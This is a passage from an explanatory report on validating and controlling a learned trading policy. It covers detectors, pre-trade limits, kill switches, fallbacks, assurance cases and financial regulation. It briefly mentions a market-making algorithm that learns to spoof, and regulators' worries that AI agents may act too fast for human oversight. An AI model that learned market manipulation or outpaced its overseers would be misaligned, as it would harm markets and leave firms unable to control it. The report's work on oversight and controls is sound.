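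Regime models also tend to look better in hindsight. When a chart shows a model identifying the 2008 crisis from its first day, the model has often used later returns to decide when the crisis began. The risk manager should ask for the probabilities the model would have given at the time.

### Ten days to notice that volatility has doubled

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, comes from quality control in factories. It looks for one particular change. To detect that daily volatility has doubled from 1% to 2%, it updates a running total *S* each day:

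*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + 0.375 × *r*ₜ² − 0.693)

Here *r*ₜ is the day's return in percent. The amount added is the logarithm of how many times more likely that return is at 2% volatility than at 1%. A move of more than 1.36% in either direction raises the total, and a smaller one lowers it, though never below zero.

The method raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold *h*. If volatility has not changed, the average time between false alarms is at least e^*h* days. To have at most one false alarm every 2,520 days on average, the risk manager sets *h* to ln 2,520, or about 7.8.

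| Day | Return | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | −0.63 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.2% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.1% | −0.24 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −3.0% | 2.68 | 3.56 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 1.84 | 5.41 |
| 6 | −2.9% | 2.46 | 7.87 (alarm) |

The moves in this example are large even for a volatility of 2%. At that volatility the average squared return is 4, so the average day adds 0.375 × 4 − 0.693 = 0.81, and the alarm takes about 7.8/0.81, or roughly ten, trading days to trigger.

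At 2% volatility, a full position loses more than $3 million on 16% of days, so a policy that always held 500 contracts would probably reach its daily loss limit once or twice in the ten days before the alarm. Lowering the threshold until the firm gets a false alarm every year instead of every ten years shortens the delay by only three days. Changing the formula won't help much either. The statistician George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, if someone knows the pattern before and after the change, no other method with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

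In a real market nobody knows either pattern exactly. The threshold of 7.8 is based on a bell curve, and a single move of 4.8% is enough to pass it. If returns have the heavier tail from the importance-sampling example (a tail index of 3), falls of 4.8% come every three or four years even when the market hasn't changed, and each one sets off a false alarm. The method can also miss a change it was not designed to detect. For example, if the number of bids halves while volatility stays at 1%, the total remains near zero.

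### What faster data change

The exchange publishes prices all day, so the firm doesn't have to wait for daily returns. If volatility doubles in every minute of the session, each one-minute return provides as much evidence as a daily return did, 0.81 on average. A session has 390 minutes, so one false alarm in 2,520 days is one in 982,800 minutes, which requires a threshold of 13.8. The alarm then detects the doubling in about 17 minutes instead of ten days. A tenfold rise in volatility would set it off within a minute or two.

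This works only if the detector uses a separate normal level for each minute. Prices usually move more just after the opening and after economic announcements, so a detector with a single normal level would raise false alarms on many mornings. The firm can also speed up detection only so far. On an ordinary day the index typically moves about 0.4 points in a second, which is not much more than the quarter-point gap between the best bid and offer. Over intervals that short, much of the apparent volatility comes from trades alternating between those two prices.

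Faster data help a risk manager notice that the market is volatile now, but they are much less useful for predicting how long the volatility will last. Seventeen volatile minutes could be the start of a crisis or the aftermath of an inflation report, and faster data don't increase the number of past crises available for comparison.

### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how different the policy's current inputs are from those in its data. Comparing each input with its own past range misses strange combinations, so testers often use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way inputs usually move together. For two inputs, each measured in standard deviations from its average, it is

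distance² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose volatility and the gap between the best bid and offer have a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. With bell curves, about 11% of seconds are at least that unusual. If volatility is two standard deviations above average and the gap is two below, the distance is 6.3, which should happen about once in 500 million seconds. Each input on its own looks equally normal in both cases.

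Other scores use neural networks. For example, the desk can train five copies of the policy from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar inputs. But copies trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. A network can also score an unfamiliar input as familiar. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs.

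Even an accurate novelty score does not measure danger, because the policy may trade sensibly in a new market and badly in a familiar one. In August 2007, the danger to quantitative funds came from other funds' positions, which would not have been among the inputs of a policy that reads only prices and its own holdings. Frequent alarms are a more ordinary problem. If the score flags one second in 10,000, it produces more than two alarms a day on average, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

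### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns almost any forecast into a range with a stated error rate. Suppose a model forecasts the trading algorithm's profit for the next minute, and the risk manager has kept 999 of the model's past errors. They sort the errors by size and take the 990th smallest. The range is the new forecast plus or minus that amount. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, the actual profit falls within the range at least 99% of the time, whether or not the errors follow a bell curve.

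It assumes that the old and new errors are interchangeable, which stops being true when the market changes. A run of misses can therefore warn the firm that the market has changed, but the firm can no longer rely on the 99%. That figure is also an average, so if one day in 200 is a crisis day, the ranges could be wrong on every crisis day and still be right more than 99% of the time.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021 that adjusts itself. It replaces the fixed error rate with α, which changes after every forecast:

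new α = α + γ × (0.01 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last range was wrong and 0 if it was right. With γ at 0.005 and α starting at 1%, one miss lowers α to about 0.5%, and a second miss in a row lowers it to 0.01%. No error among the 999 is large enough for a rate that low, so the next range is infinite. Over a long enough period this version is wrong about 1% of the time in any market. But it widens the range only after misses, and an infinite range is no use as a forecast (though it is a fair reason to stop trading).

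All these detectors produce false alarms, so the firm might respond to an alarm by cutting the position limit from 500 contracts to 100 until someone has looked at the market. If the policy earns $40,000 on an average day and profit shrinks in line with the limit, a false alarm that lasts a day costs about $32,000, which is low enough for the firm to use a fairly sensitive detector.

### Limits that need no knowledge of the model

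A pre-trade control is an automatic check, outside the model, that blocks an order before it reaches the market. FMSB points out that such controls cap the exposure a model can take on. The table gives possible settings for the example policy. A loss limit also works by blocking orders, but it isn't purely a pre-trade control because another program has to track the losses.

| Limit | Setting | What can still happen |
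|---|---|---|
| Order size | 100 contracts | Many smaller orders |
| Price | Within 0.5% of the last trade | A chain of orders that each move the price |
| Position | 500 contracts, counting open orders | Rapid buying and selling |
| Message rate | 20 orders a second | A slow build-up of contracts |
| Daily loss | $3 million | A sudden jump in the price |

The risk manager can work out what these limits guarantee with simple arithmetic, without data from past crises. With a position limit of 500 contracts, a 1% move costs at most $1.5 million, whether the orders come from a neural network, a language model or a programming error. An order to buy 100 contracts at no more than 0.5% above the last price can cost at most 100 × 30 points × $50, or $150,000, more than buying them at the last price.

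However, each limit leaves a gap. If ten sell orders each push the price down by 0.5%, the price falls by almost 5%, yet every order passes the price check. The firm could instead compare each order's price with the price five minutes earlier, but in a genuine fall this would block the sales that reduce the policy's risk.

A position limit does not stop the policy from trading back and forth. Suppose a fault makes it buy and sell 100 contracts every second in orders of ten, losing the quarter-point gap each time. Its position keeps returning to zero while it loses $1,250 a second. The loss limit would stop it after 40 minutes, and a cap on how often it may repeat a trade would stop it much sooner.

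The loss limit is the least dependable of the five because it takes effect only after a loss. If the policy holds 500 contracts and the next available price is 7% lower, it loses $10.5 million, which is three and a half times its limit and more than the $10 million deposit behind the position. Such a drop could happen overnight or while the exchange has paused trading.

To bound the loss from a jump, the firm has to limit the position in advance:

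largest position = acceptable loss / (size of jump × $300,000)

| Jump in the index | Largest position for a $3 million loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 200 contracts |
| 7% | 142 contracts |
| 10% | 100 contracts |
| 20.5% | 48 contracts |

Someone still has to decide how large a jump to prepare for, and estimates of rare falls are imprecise. But that person no longer has to predict what the policy will do.

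Limits on size and price are also poor at catching manipulation. In FMSB's scenario of a market-making algorithm that learns to spoof, every order could be small enough to pass. FMSB therefore wants additional controls that look for prohibited patterns across many orders, though these usually detect a pattern only after part of it has occurred.

### The seconds before a kill switch acts

A kill switch cancels an algorithm's open orders and stops it from sending more. Suppose a fault makes the example policy send 20 orders a second, each to buy ten contracts at a price that sellers will accept. The orders pass the size and price checks and stay just within the message limit. If the switch acts after five seconds, the policy will have bought 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 contracts, worth $300 million. A 1% fall in the index would then cost $3 million. Five seconds would be quick for a person, who has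 to see the alert, decide it is real and press the button.

The position limit should prevent this, but it may not if it counts only trades that the exchange has confirmed. If the confirmations arrive five seconds late, the firm's recorded position stays at zero throughout. A limit that also counts open orders blocks every order after the 50th, two and a half seconds into the fault.

The kill switch should run on a different machine from the policy, since whatever breaks one might break the other. Many exchanges will also cancel a firm's orders automatically if its connection drops. Without this protection, if the firm's computer crashed, others could trade against quotes it had left in the market at old prices.

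The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (February 2026) record discussions among people from banks, technology companies and universities. Members thought AI agents might make decisions too quickly for people to oversee them through kill switches and circuit breakers. Some also worried that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions.

### How a stop can do harm

When the kill switch cancels the example policy's orders, the policy may still hold 500 contracts. If the firm sells them at once, it must accept whatever bids remain. By the square-root formula, the impact of such a sale in a crisis would cost $913,000, or $4.1 million if 19 other firms were each selling as much. Stopping the policy and selling its contracts immediately can therefore cost more than the fault that triggered the kill switch.

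Stopping an algorithm can also leave a hedge incomplete. Suppose another desk at the firm has bought $150 million of shares and relies on the algorithm to sell 500 index futures against them. If the kill switch stops it after 200 contracts, $90 million of the shares remain unhedged, and a 3% fall would cost the firm $2.7 million. The algorithm's own record would show a safe stop but not this loss.

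Automatic stops can also remove many bids from the market at once if firms choose similar triggers. If 20 market makers each bid for 50 contracts and each stops when volatility triples, bids for 1,000 contracts disappear together. Near the bottom of the Flash Crash in 2010, the whole buying side was about that size. If the price falls as a result, it may set off loss limits at other firms. A firm can avoid obvious round numbers in its own triggers, but it can't see its rivals' triggers.

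Rivals might exploit a stop. If they learn that the policy sells everything after losing $3 million, they can push the price down when the policy is close to that loss, then buy the contracts cheaply. This is a reason to keep the triggers secret and to avoid a rule that always sells immediately.

### Freezing, hedging and handing over to a fallback

After the learned policy stops, the firm can deal with the remaining position in several ways. It can freeze, cancelling all orders and holding the position. It can hedge, for example by selling a future on a different share index. Or it can hand control to a fallback, which is a simple, well-understood rule.

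Suppose the policy holds 500 contracts on a crisis day with volatility of 5%. Bids at the five best prices total only 50 contracts, and other traders replenish them every ten seconds. The risk manager's rule of conduct limits the fallback to selling 10% of the bids every ten seconds, so it sells five contracts at a time and finishes in about 17 minutes. The table compares the results, with the hedge set to the best size for the given correlation.

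| Action | Standard deviation of profit or loss over the next trading day | Estimated market impact |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | $7.5 million | None |
| Hedge with a correlation of 0.95 | $2.3 million | Depends on the other market |
| Hedge with a correlation of 0.8 | $4.5 million | Depends on the other market |
| Fallback sells over 17 minutes | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |

The fallback looks best here, but only if the firm knows what it holds. If a faulty position record shows 500 contracts when the true position is zero, the fallback would sell 500 contracts and create the risk it was supposed to remove. In that case the firm should freeze first and check its position with the exchange.

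Hedging is most useful when the firm's own market has closed or run out of buyers. It works less well if the two indices stop moving together, and it adds a second position that someone must later unwind. Options can limit the loss more reliably, but they are expensive once a crisis has started.

The firm must also hand over to the fallback early enough to keep the total loss within $3 million. Selling the position in these conditions has an expected impact of $0.9 million, and a price move of two standard deviations against the firm would cost another $1.8 million, so the fallback has to take over when the policy has lost only $0.3 million. On a normal day, with volatility of 1% and bids for 200 contracts, the same calculation gives about $0.2 million for the sale, so the policy can lose $2.8 million first. A fixed trigger of $3 million is too late in both cases, especially in a crisis.

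A policy with a full position loses $0.3 million when the index falls by 0.2%, so on a crisis day the fallback would take over almost immediately. The firm would do better to lower the position limit as bids thin out. The desk should also test the fallback from the conditions in which it would take over, usually a large position and a falling price. A backtest that starts the fallback each day with no position is little use for this.

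### Rules in the European Union

The main EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, someone chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the position, and the number of venues. Its testing methods must ensure that the algorithm keeps working in stressed markets, does not contribute to market disorder, and can be switched off when necessary.

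RTS 6 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every venue. For this, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The requirement does not cover positions the firm already holds, such as 500 contracts it has bought.

Each year the firm must test whether its systems can withstand market stress. RTS 6 specifies only two tests, both of capacity, at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A system that passes could still send terrible orders in a crash, and after six calm months, twice the previous maximum might not be very much. The firm must separately monitor for market manipulation, but those alerts can come as late as the following day, which is far too slow to prevent a flash crash.

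In its non-binding briefing of February 2026, ESMA explains how it expects supervisors to apply these rules. Linklaters reports that the part on pre-trade controls draws on a review that followed the Nordic flash crash. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, while a soft block warns a trader, who can still send the order, as the Citi trader did in 2022.

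A soft block is of limited use for a learned policy. The example policy sends two orders a second, so an order is out of date by the time a person has read the warning. The firm could still use a soft block as an early alarm, set at 400 contracts for instance, and keep the hard block at 500.

The controls CMS lists include price limits, maximum order values and volumes, message limits, and throttles on repeated automatic execution. These throttles disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a member of staff turns it back on, and would catch the policy that buys and sells in circles. The controls also cover market makers' quotes. ESMA wants firms to base the settings on data, record their reasons, and keep statistics on how often each control blocks an order. The risk manager can use those statistics to find limits that have never blocked an order, which might be too loose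 or, like Knight's, not connected.

Firms remain responsible for algorithms they buy from suppliers, and must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. If a language-model agent runs on another company's computers, the firm needs a switch at its own connection to the exchange, where it can block the agent's orders even if it can't reach the supplier.

### Rules in the United States

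The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5 six months after the Flash Crash. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one, and requires controls that systematically limit the brokers' and dealers' financial exposure. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' self-regulatory body, adds that firms must test the controls periodically. The chief executive's yearly certification is based on those tests.

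The rule was already in force when Knight made its losses in 2012, and the SEC penalised Knight for breaking it. A legal duty to have controls is therefore weak evidence that a firm's controls work. The risk manager can get better evidence by sending deliberately faulty orders through a test copy of the system and checking that it blocks them.

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* covers only access to trading in securities, so it does not apply to the index future in the example policy. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, adopted principles in 2020 that require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading. A firm that trades both shares and futures in one strategy may therefore have to satisfy different rules for each.

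### Whether a person can approve every action

A firm could avoid many of these problems if a person approved each order. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a 30 June speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor, says that relying on human approval for all actions by AI agents is "unlikely to be realistic". The example policy sends 46,800 orders a day, so checking them at five seconds each would take 65 hours. A person can also approve an order without paying much attention, as happened with Citi's 711 warnings.

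Approval is more practical for an agent that trades 56 shares once a week, because a person could compare each proposed trade with the firm's limits. For faster systems, people have to approve the limits instead of the orders. The June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describes a similar idea, "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the fixed code that carries out its decisions. Consortium members also noted that human approval may not be practical everywhere. Earlier that month, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had called AI agents a distinct challenge to human oversight, according to Seers (2026).

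### Switches for the whole market

Controls at one firm cannot stop many firms from selling together. Breeden therefore asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a research question, along with whether developers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives.

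*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) used the phrase again on 30 September, when it reported on an article by the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey. His subject was wider than trading. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he was concerned about advanced models that improve themselves, and wanted testing before and after release to ensure that intervention is "both possible and effective". *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) describes this as a call for an agreed way for authorities to test such models and intervene. This could matter for language-model agents, but it would not apply to a futures market maker with 73,000 parameters.

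Markets already have circuit breakers that stop trading for everyone. Trading in US shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. During the Flash Crash, the price of the E-mini steadied after a five-second pause in trading. That is encouraging, though a single case can't show what would have happened without the pause.

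China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Under a new rule, trading paused when the main share index had fallen 5% and ended for the day at 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day, 4 January, and again on the 7th, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. They suspected that investors had rushed to sell before trading was halted, and that this had pulled prices towards the limit. The gap of two percentage points between the limits was probably too small, so the case is stronger evidence against that design than against pauses in general.

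A switch that stopped only AI traders would also require an exchange to know which orders came from AI, and firms may disagree about whether a system with one learned module counts. The switch could also remove buyers. If learned market makers supplied 600 of the 1,000 bids in the book, stopping them would leave 400 for everyone else to sell into. A short pause for all traders avoids that problem and has a better record. But it also stops people from reducing their risk, and the example policy would still hold the same 500 contracts when the market reopened, whatever the new price.

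## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

No single test or control can justify letting the example policy trade. A backtest covers only past crises, and a kill switch can leave the firm holding 500 contracts. The risk manager has to combine the evidence and notice where several pieces rest on the same guess. Railway and aircraft engineers who face this problem often write an *assurance case*, an argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it and states its assumptions.

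### Claims, evidence and objections

A short assurance case for one limit might look like this:

- Claim: the policy's position never exceeds 100 contracts.
- Evidence: a proof about the order filter, and a log in which a test copy of the system blocked 10,000 oversized orders.
- Argument: every order passes through the filter, and the filter never lets through an order that could take the position past 100.
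- Assumption: no order can reach the exchange by another route.

John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University call a reviewer's objections *defeaters*. A reviewer can attack the claim directly, by finding a day on which the position reached 112. They can attack the evidence, by showing that the test copy was running last month's code. Or they can accept the evidence but argue that it doesn't support the claim. For example, if all 10,000 test orders were buy orders, the log is no evidence that the filter blocks oversized sales.

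A checklist records only whether something exists or has happened. Knight could have ticked a box for having a position limit, even though the limit didn't stop orders. In an assurance case, someone would have had to explain how the limit stopped them. But a checklist is better for routine steps that people forget. The item "Confirm that all eight servers run the new code" would probably have saved Knight, so the risk manager should use both a checklist and an assurance case.

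Critics usually say that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. The people who write one want to show that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe regardless, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A trading desk could make the same mistake about an algorithm that did well in a backtest covering ten years.

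Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe rather than safe. The risk manager could ask someone outside the desk to write the case that the policy will cause a serious loss within a year. Before it runs a test, the desk should also state which result would make it withdraw the policy.

### A case for the example policy

Suppose the desk asks for 500 contracts and the risk manager considers 100, with the daily loss limit cut in proportion to $600,000. The case makes two claims about the coming year:

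1. The policy will not lose more than $7 million in a day, unless the index jumps by more than 20.5%.
2. The policy will lose more than $200,000 on no more than 1% of days.

The $7 million covers a loss of $600,000 followed by a 20.5% jump like the one in October 1987, which would cost another $6.15 million on 100 contracts. The remaining $250,000 is for the cost of selling them.

| Step | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
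|---|---|---|
| Limits bound the loss, except in a price jump | Proof about the filter, tests with faulty orders | The filter's record of positions and open orders is correct |
| Tests cover named classes of market | Replays, searches for failures, simulated markets | Simulated buyers leave about as fast as real ones |
| Monitoring and a fallback cover other markets | Measured delays, tests of the fallback in falling markets | The change is visible before most of the loss |
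| Capital of $7 million covers what remains | The position limit and the fall of 1987 | The money is still there when other desks lose too |

The first claim depends only on the limits and the capital, so it would hold even if every simulation were worthless. The second depends on the tests, the monitoring and the fallback, and is much weaker.

The named classes might be sudden moves of up to 5%, slides that last all day, and days when most bids disappear. A reviewer should ask how anyone could tell during the trading day which class the market belongs to. A slow slide can turn into an 8% drop after lunch, when the policy already holds 100 contracts. Monitoring is supposed to cover such cases, but a detector that needs 17 minutes would react too late to a jump.

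Setting aside the $7 million also costs the firm $700,000 a year, before any trading losses, if it could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money. A policy that earns $40,000 a day with 500 contracts might earn $8,000 a day with 100, or $2 million a year, so this cost would take about a third of the profit. The firm also needs to hold part of the $7 million in cash, because clearing houses often require larger deposits during a crisis and want the money quickly.

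### Two tests in one simulator

The search for failures and the tests with traders who react to the algorithm may both run in the desk's own simulator. If the simulated buyers stay in the market too long during a crash, both results will look too good, and the second will add little evidence to the first.

Suppose the risk manager is 50% confident that the policy is safe, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the simulator is so forgiving that any policy passes every test. If the simulator is sound, a safe policy always passes, and a dangerous one has a 10% chance of passing each test. A dangerous policy then passes one test with probability

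0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

One pass therefore raises the risk manager's confidence to 1/1.37, or 73%. A dangerous policy passes two tests with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307, so the second pass raises confidence only to 76.5%. No number of further passes could raise it above 76.9%.

If the second test ran in another simulator, with an independent 30% chance of being too forgiving, a dangerous policy would pass both tests with probability 0.37², about 0.137. Confidence would then reach 88%. Simulators are rarely that independent, because their developers calibrate them on the same few crises. The reviewer can look for this problem by listing the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and marking any that appear twice.

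### From shadow trading to the approved limit

In *shadow trading*, the policy receives live market data and generates orders, but the firm records them instead of sending them. Each evening, the desk replays the day's data through the backtest and compares the two sets of orders. They should be identical, because the example policy always returns the same orders for the same inputs. A difference points to a software fault, such as prices that arrive late or a program that keeps quoting an expiring contract after most traders have moved to the next one.

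Shadow trading can't show whether anyone would have filled the orders, so the next stage is to trade a few contracts. Suppose the backtest predicts an average gain of $6 per contract ten seconds after a trade. On an ordinary day, the price typically moves by about $63 a contract in ten seconds. If the policy makes 200 separate one-contract trades a day, it makes 4,000 in 20 days, and the average gain has a standard error of $63/√4,000, or about $1. The desk can therefore tell within a month whether the real gain is $6 or $2. It would need longer to tell from daily profits.

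A release plan might look like this, with invented times and conditions:

| Stage | Position limit | Shortest time | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0 | 1 month | Live orders match the evening replay |
| Small | 10 contracts | 3 months | Gain per trade within $2 of the backtest |
| Medium | 50 contracts | 6 months | Market impact close to the estimate, no unexplained blocked orders |
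| Approved limit | 100 contracts | Until the policy changes | |

The risk manager should set these conditions before the first trade, because the desk will later have profits to point to. The plan also needs conditions for moving back a stage.

Small trades reveal little about market impact. By the square-root formula, selling ten contracts on a normal day moves the price by about 0.15 points, less than the quarter-point gap between the best bid and offer. A ten-contract limit also leaves the policy untested at the large positions where it might behave badly. The desk can partly fix this by multiplying the policy's position input by 50 and dividing its orders by 50, so that holding ten contracts produces the same input as holding 500 did in training.

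The first three stages take ten months. If crises arrive at random, four times a decade on average, there is a 72% chance that none arrives in that time. The firm could require the policy to get through a crisis, instead of a set number of months, before it trades more than 100 contracts, but getting through one more would only lower the upper bound on its chance of failing in the next from 53% to 45%. Starting small protects the firm mainly by reducing the loss from an early failure. A 7% jump against ten contracts loses $210,000.

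### When the policy changes

After retraining, the proof about the filter still holds, but the desk has to repeat the backtest, the search for failures and any proofs about the network. It should also test the new version on every failure it found in earlier ones.

It can also run the old and new versions on all 59 million recorded market states and look at where their orders differ. Even a difference in 0.1% of states amounts to 59,000 seconds, or two and a half trading days, which could all belong to one crisis.

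If the desk retrains every month, no version will finish a ten-month release. The desk could retrain once a year instead. Or the risk manager could approve the training procedure and let each new version trade after a shorter set of tests, while the old one stays ready to take over. Each version would still need the crash tests, because even if twelve in a row had passed them, the upper bound on the chance that the next one fails would be 22%.

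A policy that learns continuously keeps changing after it is approved, so the risk manager can make the approval lapse when the policy's behaviour has changed too much. Each night, a program could give the policy a fixed set of market states, including crashes, and compare its orders with those of the approved version. If any order differed by more than five contracts, the firm would go back to the approved version.

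The risk manager has to compare the current policy with the approved version rather than the previous day's. Suppose the approved policy sells 100 contracts in a certain crash, and during a calm spell that number falls by one each day. A comparison with the day before never shows a difference of more than one contract, yet after 60 days the policy sells only 40. A comparison with the approved version triggers an alarm on the sixth day. Even this can miss changes in how the policy behaves in market states outside the fixed set, so freezing the parameters is much easier.

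### Independent validation and SR 26-2

Banks already have a discipline for such decisions, called *model risk management*, which covers a model's development, approval, use and monitoring. Its central step is independent validation, in which people who did not build the model look for its errors and limits.

The main US text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Fed and two other banking regulators issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, their guidance from 2011. SR 26-2 describes "effective challenge" as the work of objective experts who have the skill to criticise a model, enough independence to do so honestly, and enough standing in the firm to get it changed. Without that standing, a validator could document a fault in the example policy but not delay its launch.

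Validation under SR 26-2 consists of examining the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and checking that monitoring continues after approval. Where theory is of little use, as with a neural network, validators may compare the model with others instead. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model earlier if it takes precautions such as tighter limits. A trading desk will be tempted to invoke this exception often.

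The regulators also want banks to consider risks that models share through common data, assumptions or methods. If two desks test their policies in the same simulator, one mistake in it could make both fail on the same day.

SR 26-2 is not binding. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it may not apply to the firm in the example.

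The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover language-model agents. It clearly covers a network that forecasts prices. The example policy is harder to classify because it isn't generative but does choose its own actions, and the guidance doesn't define "agentic". The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software unless it is based on statistical, economic or financial theory. That probably excludes the order filter, which the first claim in the assurance case depends on.

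### What regulators have done about AI agents since

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says regulators will issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still "planned" on 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note from the consultancy CRA. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

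Banks with AI agents have still had to answer questions about them. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

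The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework mainly for generative and agentic AI. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority people have given it and how closely they oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

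Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how banks might adapt validation to models that change often or give different answers to the same input. Banks may also reassess a system after any material change. The framework is a guide to the questions an examiner might ask. It creates no new requirements for banks, so an agent does not have to meet it.

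### The UK's SS1/23 and the Financial Stability Board

The UK's equivalent, SS1/23, has been in force since May 2024 and sets out what the PRA expects from banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk.

SS1/23 doesn't exclude generative or agentic AI, and FMSB describes it as neutral about technology. The PRA also wants banks to consider applying it to complex rule-based algorithms that affect important decisions, even if they don't count as models. Both points make it a better fit for the example policy, which relies heavily on a simple filter. But SS1/23 was written before language-model agents were common, and banks have to work out for themselves how to validate one.

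The Financial Stability Board's 12 "sound practices" deal specifically with AI. The FSB (2026) published a draft for consultation in June, and *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported the release of the final version in October. The draft covered board oversight, accountability, model choice, data, explainability, performance and human oversight, among other topics, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) notes that the practices are not new international standards but will probably influence supervisors. Because they are broad enough to cover both customer-service chatbots and market makers, they leave the choice of tests to the firm.

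### The case for and against AI-specific rules

FMSB opposes separate rules for AI in trading. It argues that any line between AI and other techniques may be artificial or soon outdated, and that risk comes from the scope and complexity of a task rather than the technique. Knight's loss supports this, since a rule for AI would not have applied to its router. Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use tools they already have.

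*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly but objects that regulators removed it without a replacement. SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with a named owner and validator. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and a mistake can spread through all of them without anyone being clearly responsible. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general also want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance.

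FMSB is right that limits on orders and losses should be the same for every algorithm. But its members would have to follow any new rules, and its own example of market-making algorithms that learn weakens its case against them, because it concedes that so much autonomy would make it difficult to decide how to test a system under existing rules.

General guidance on validation works best when the model stays the same after testing and the test data are new to it. A language-model agent can meet neither condition, because its provider may update it and its training data may cover every past crisis. The case for AI-specific standards of evidence, such as fixed model versions and tests on dates after the training cutoff, is therefore good, and much stronger than the case for a separate licence to trade with AI.

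### A simpler algorithm that uses what the network learned

It is fairer to compare the example policy with a readable policy, or with a simple algorithm that uses a neural network only for forecasts, than with not trading at all. The desk's proposal will probably compare it with not trading, which makes refusing the policy look like giving up $10 million a year.

In FMSB's illustrative case of a currency dealer, language models turn news and central bank reports into signals, but several steps separate the models from any quote. For the index future, a network could forecast the price ten seconds ahead and pass the forecast to the hand-written market maker with three rules. Depending on the forecast, that program would move both its quotes up a quarter-point, down a quarter-point or not at all. If the network wrongly predicted a rise of 1,000 points, the quotes would still move only a quarter-point.

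Suppose the forecast gets stuck on "up". The program bids too high and buys more than it sells. But it lowers its quotes by a quarter-point for every 100 contracts it buys, so after 100 contracts this cancels the effect of the stuck forecast. The fault adds about 100 contracts to its usual position, and a 1% fall then costs an extra $300,000. If the program trades 2,000 contracts a day at prices a quarter-point worse than they should be, that costs another $25,000 a day.

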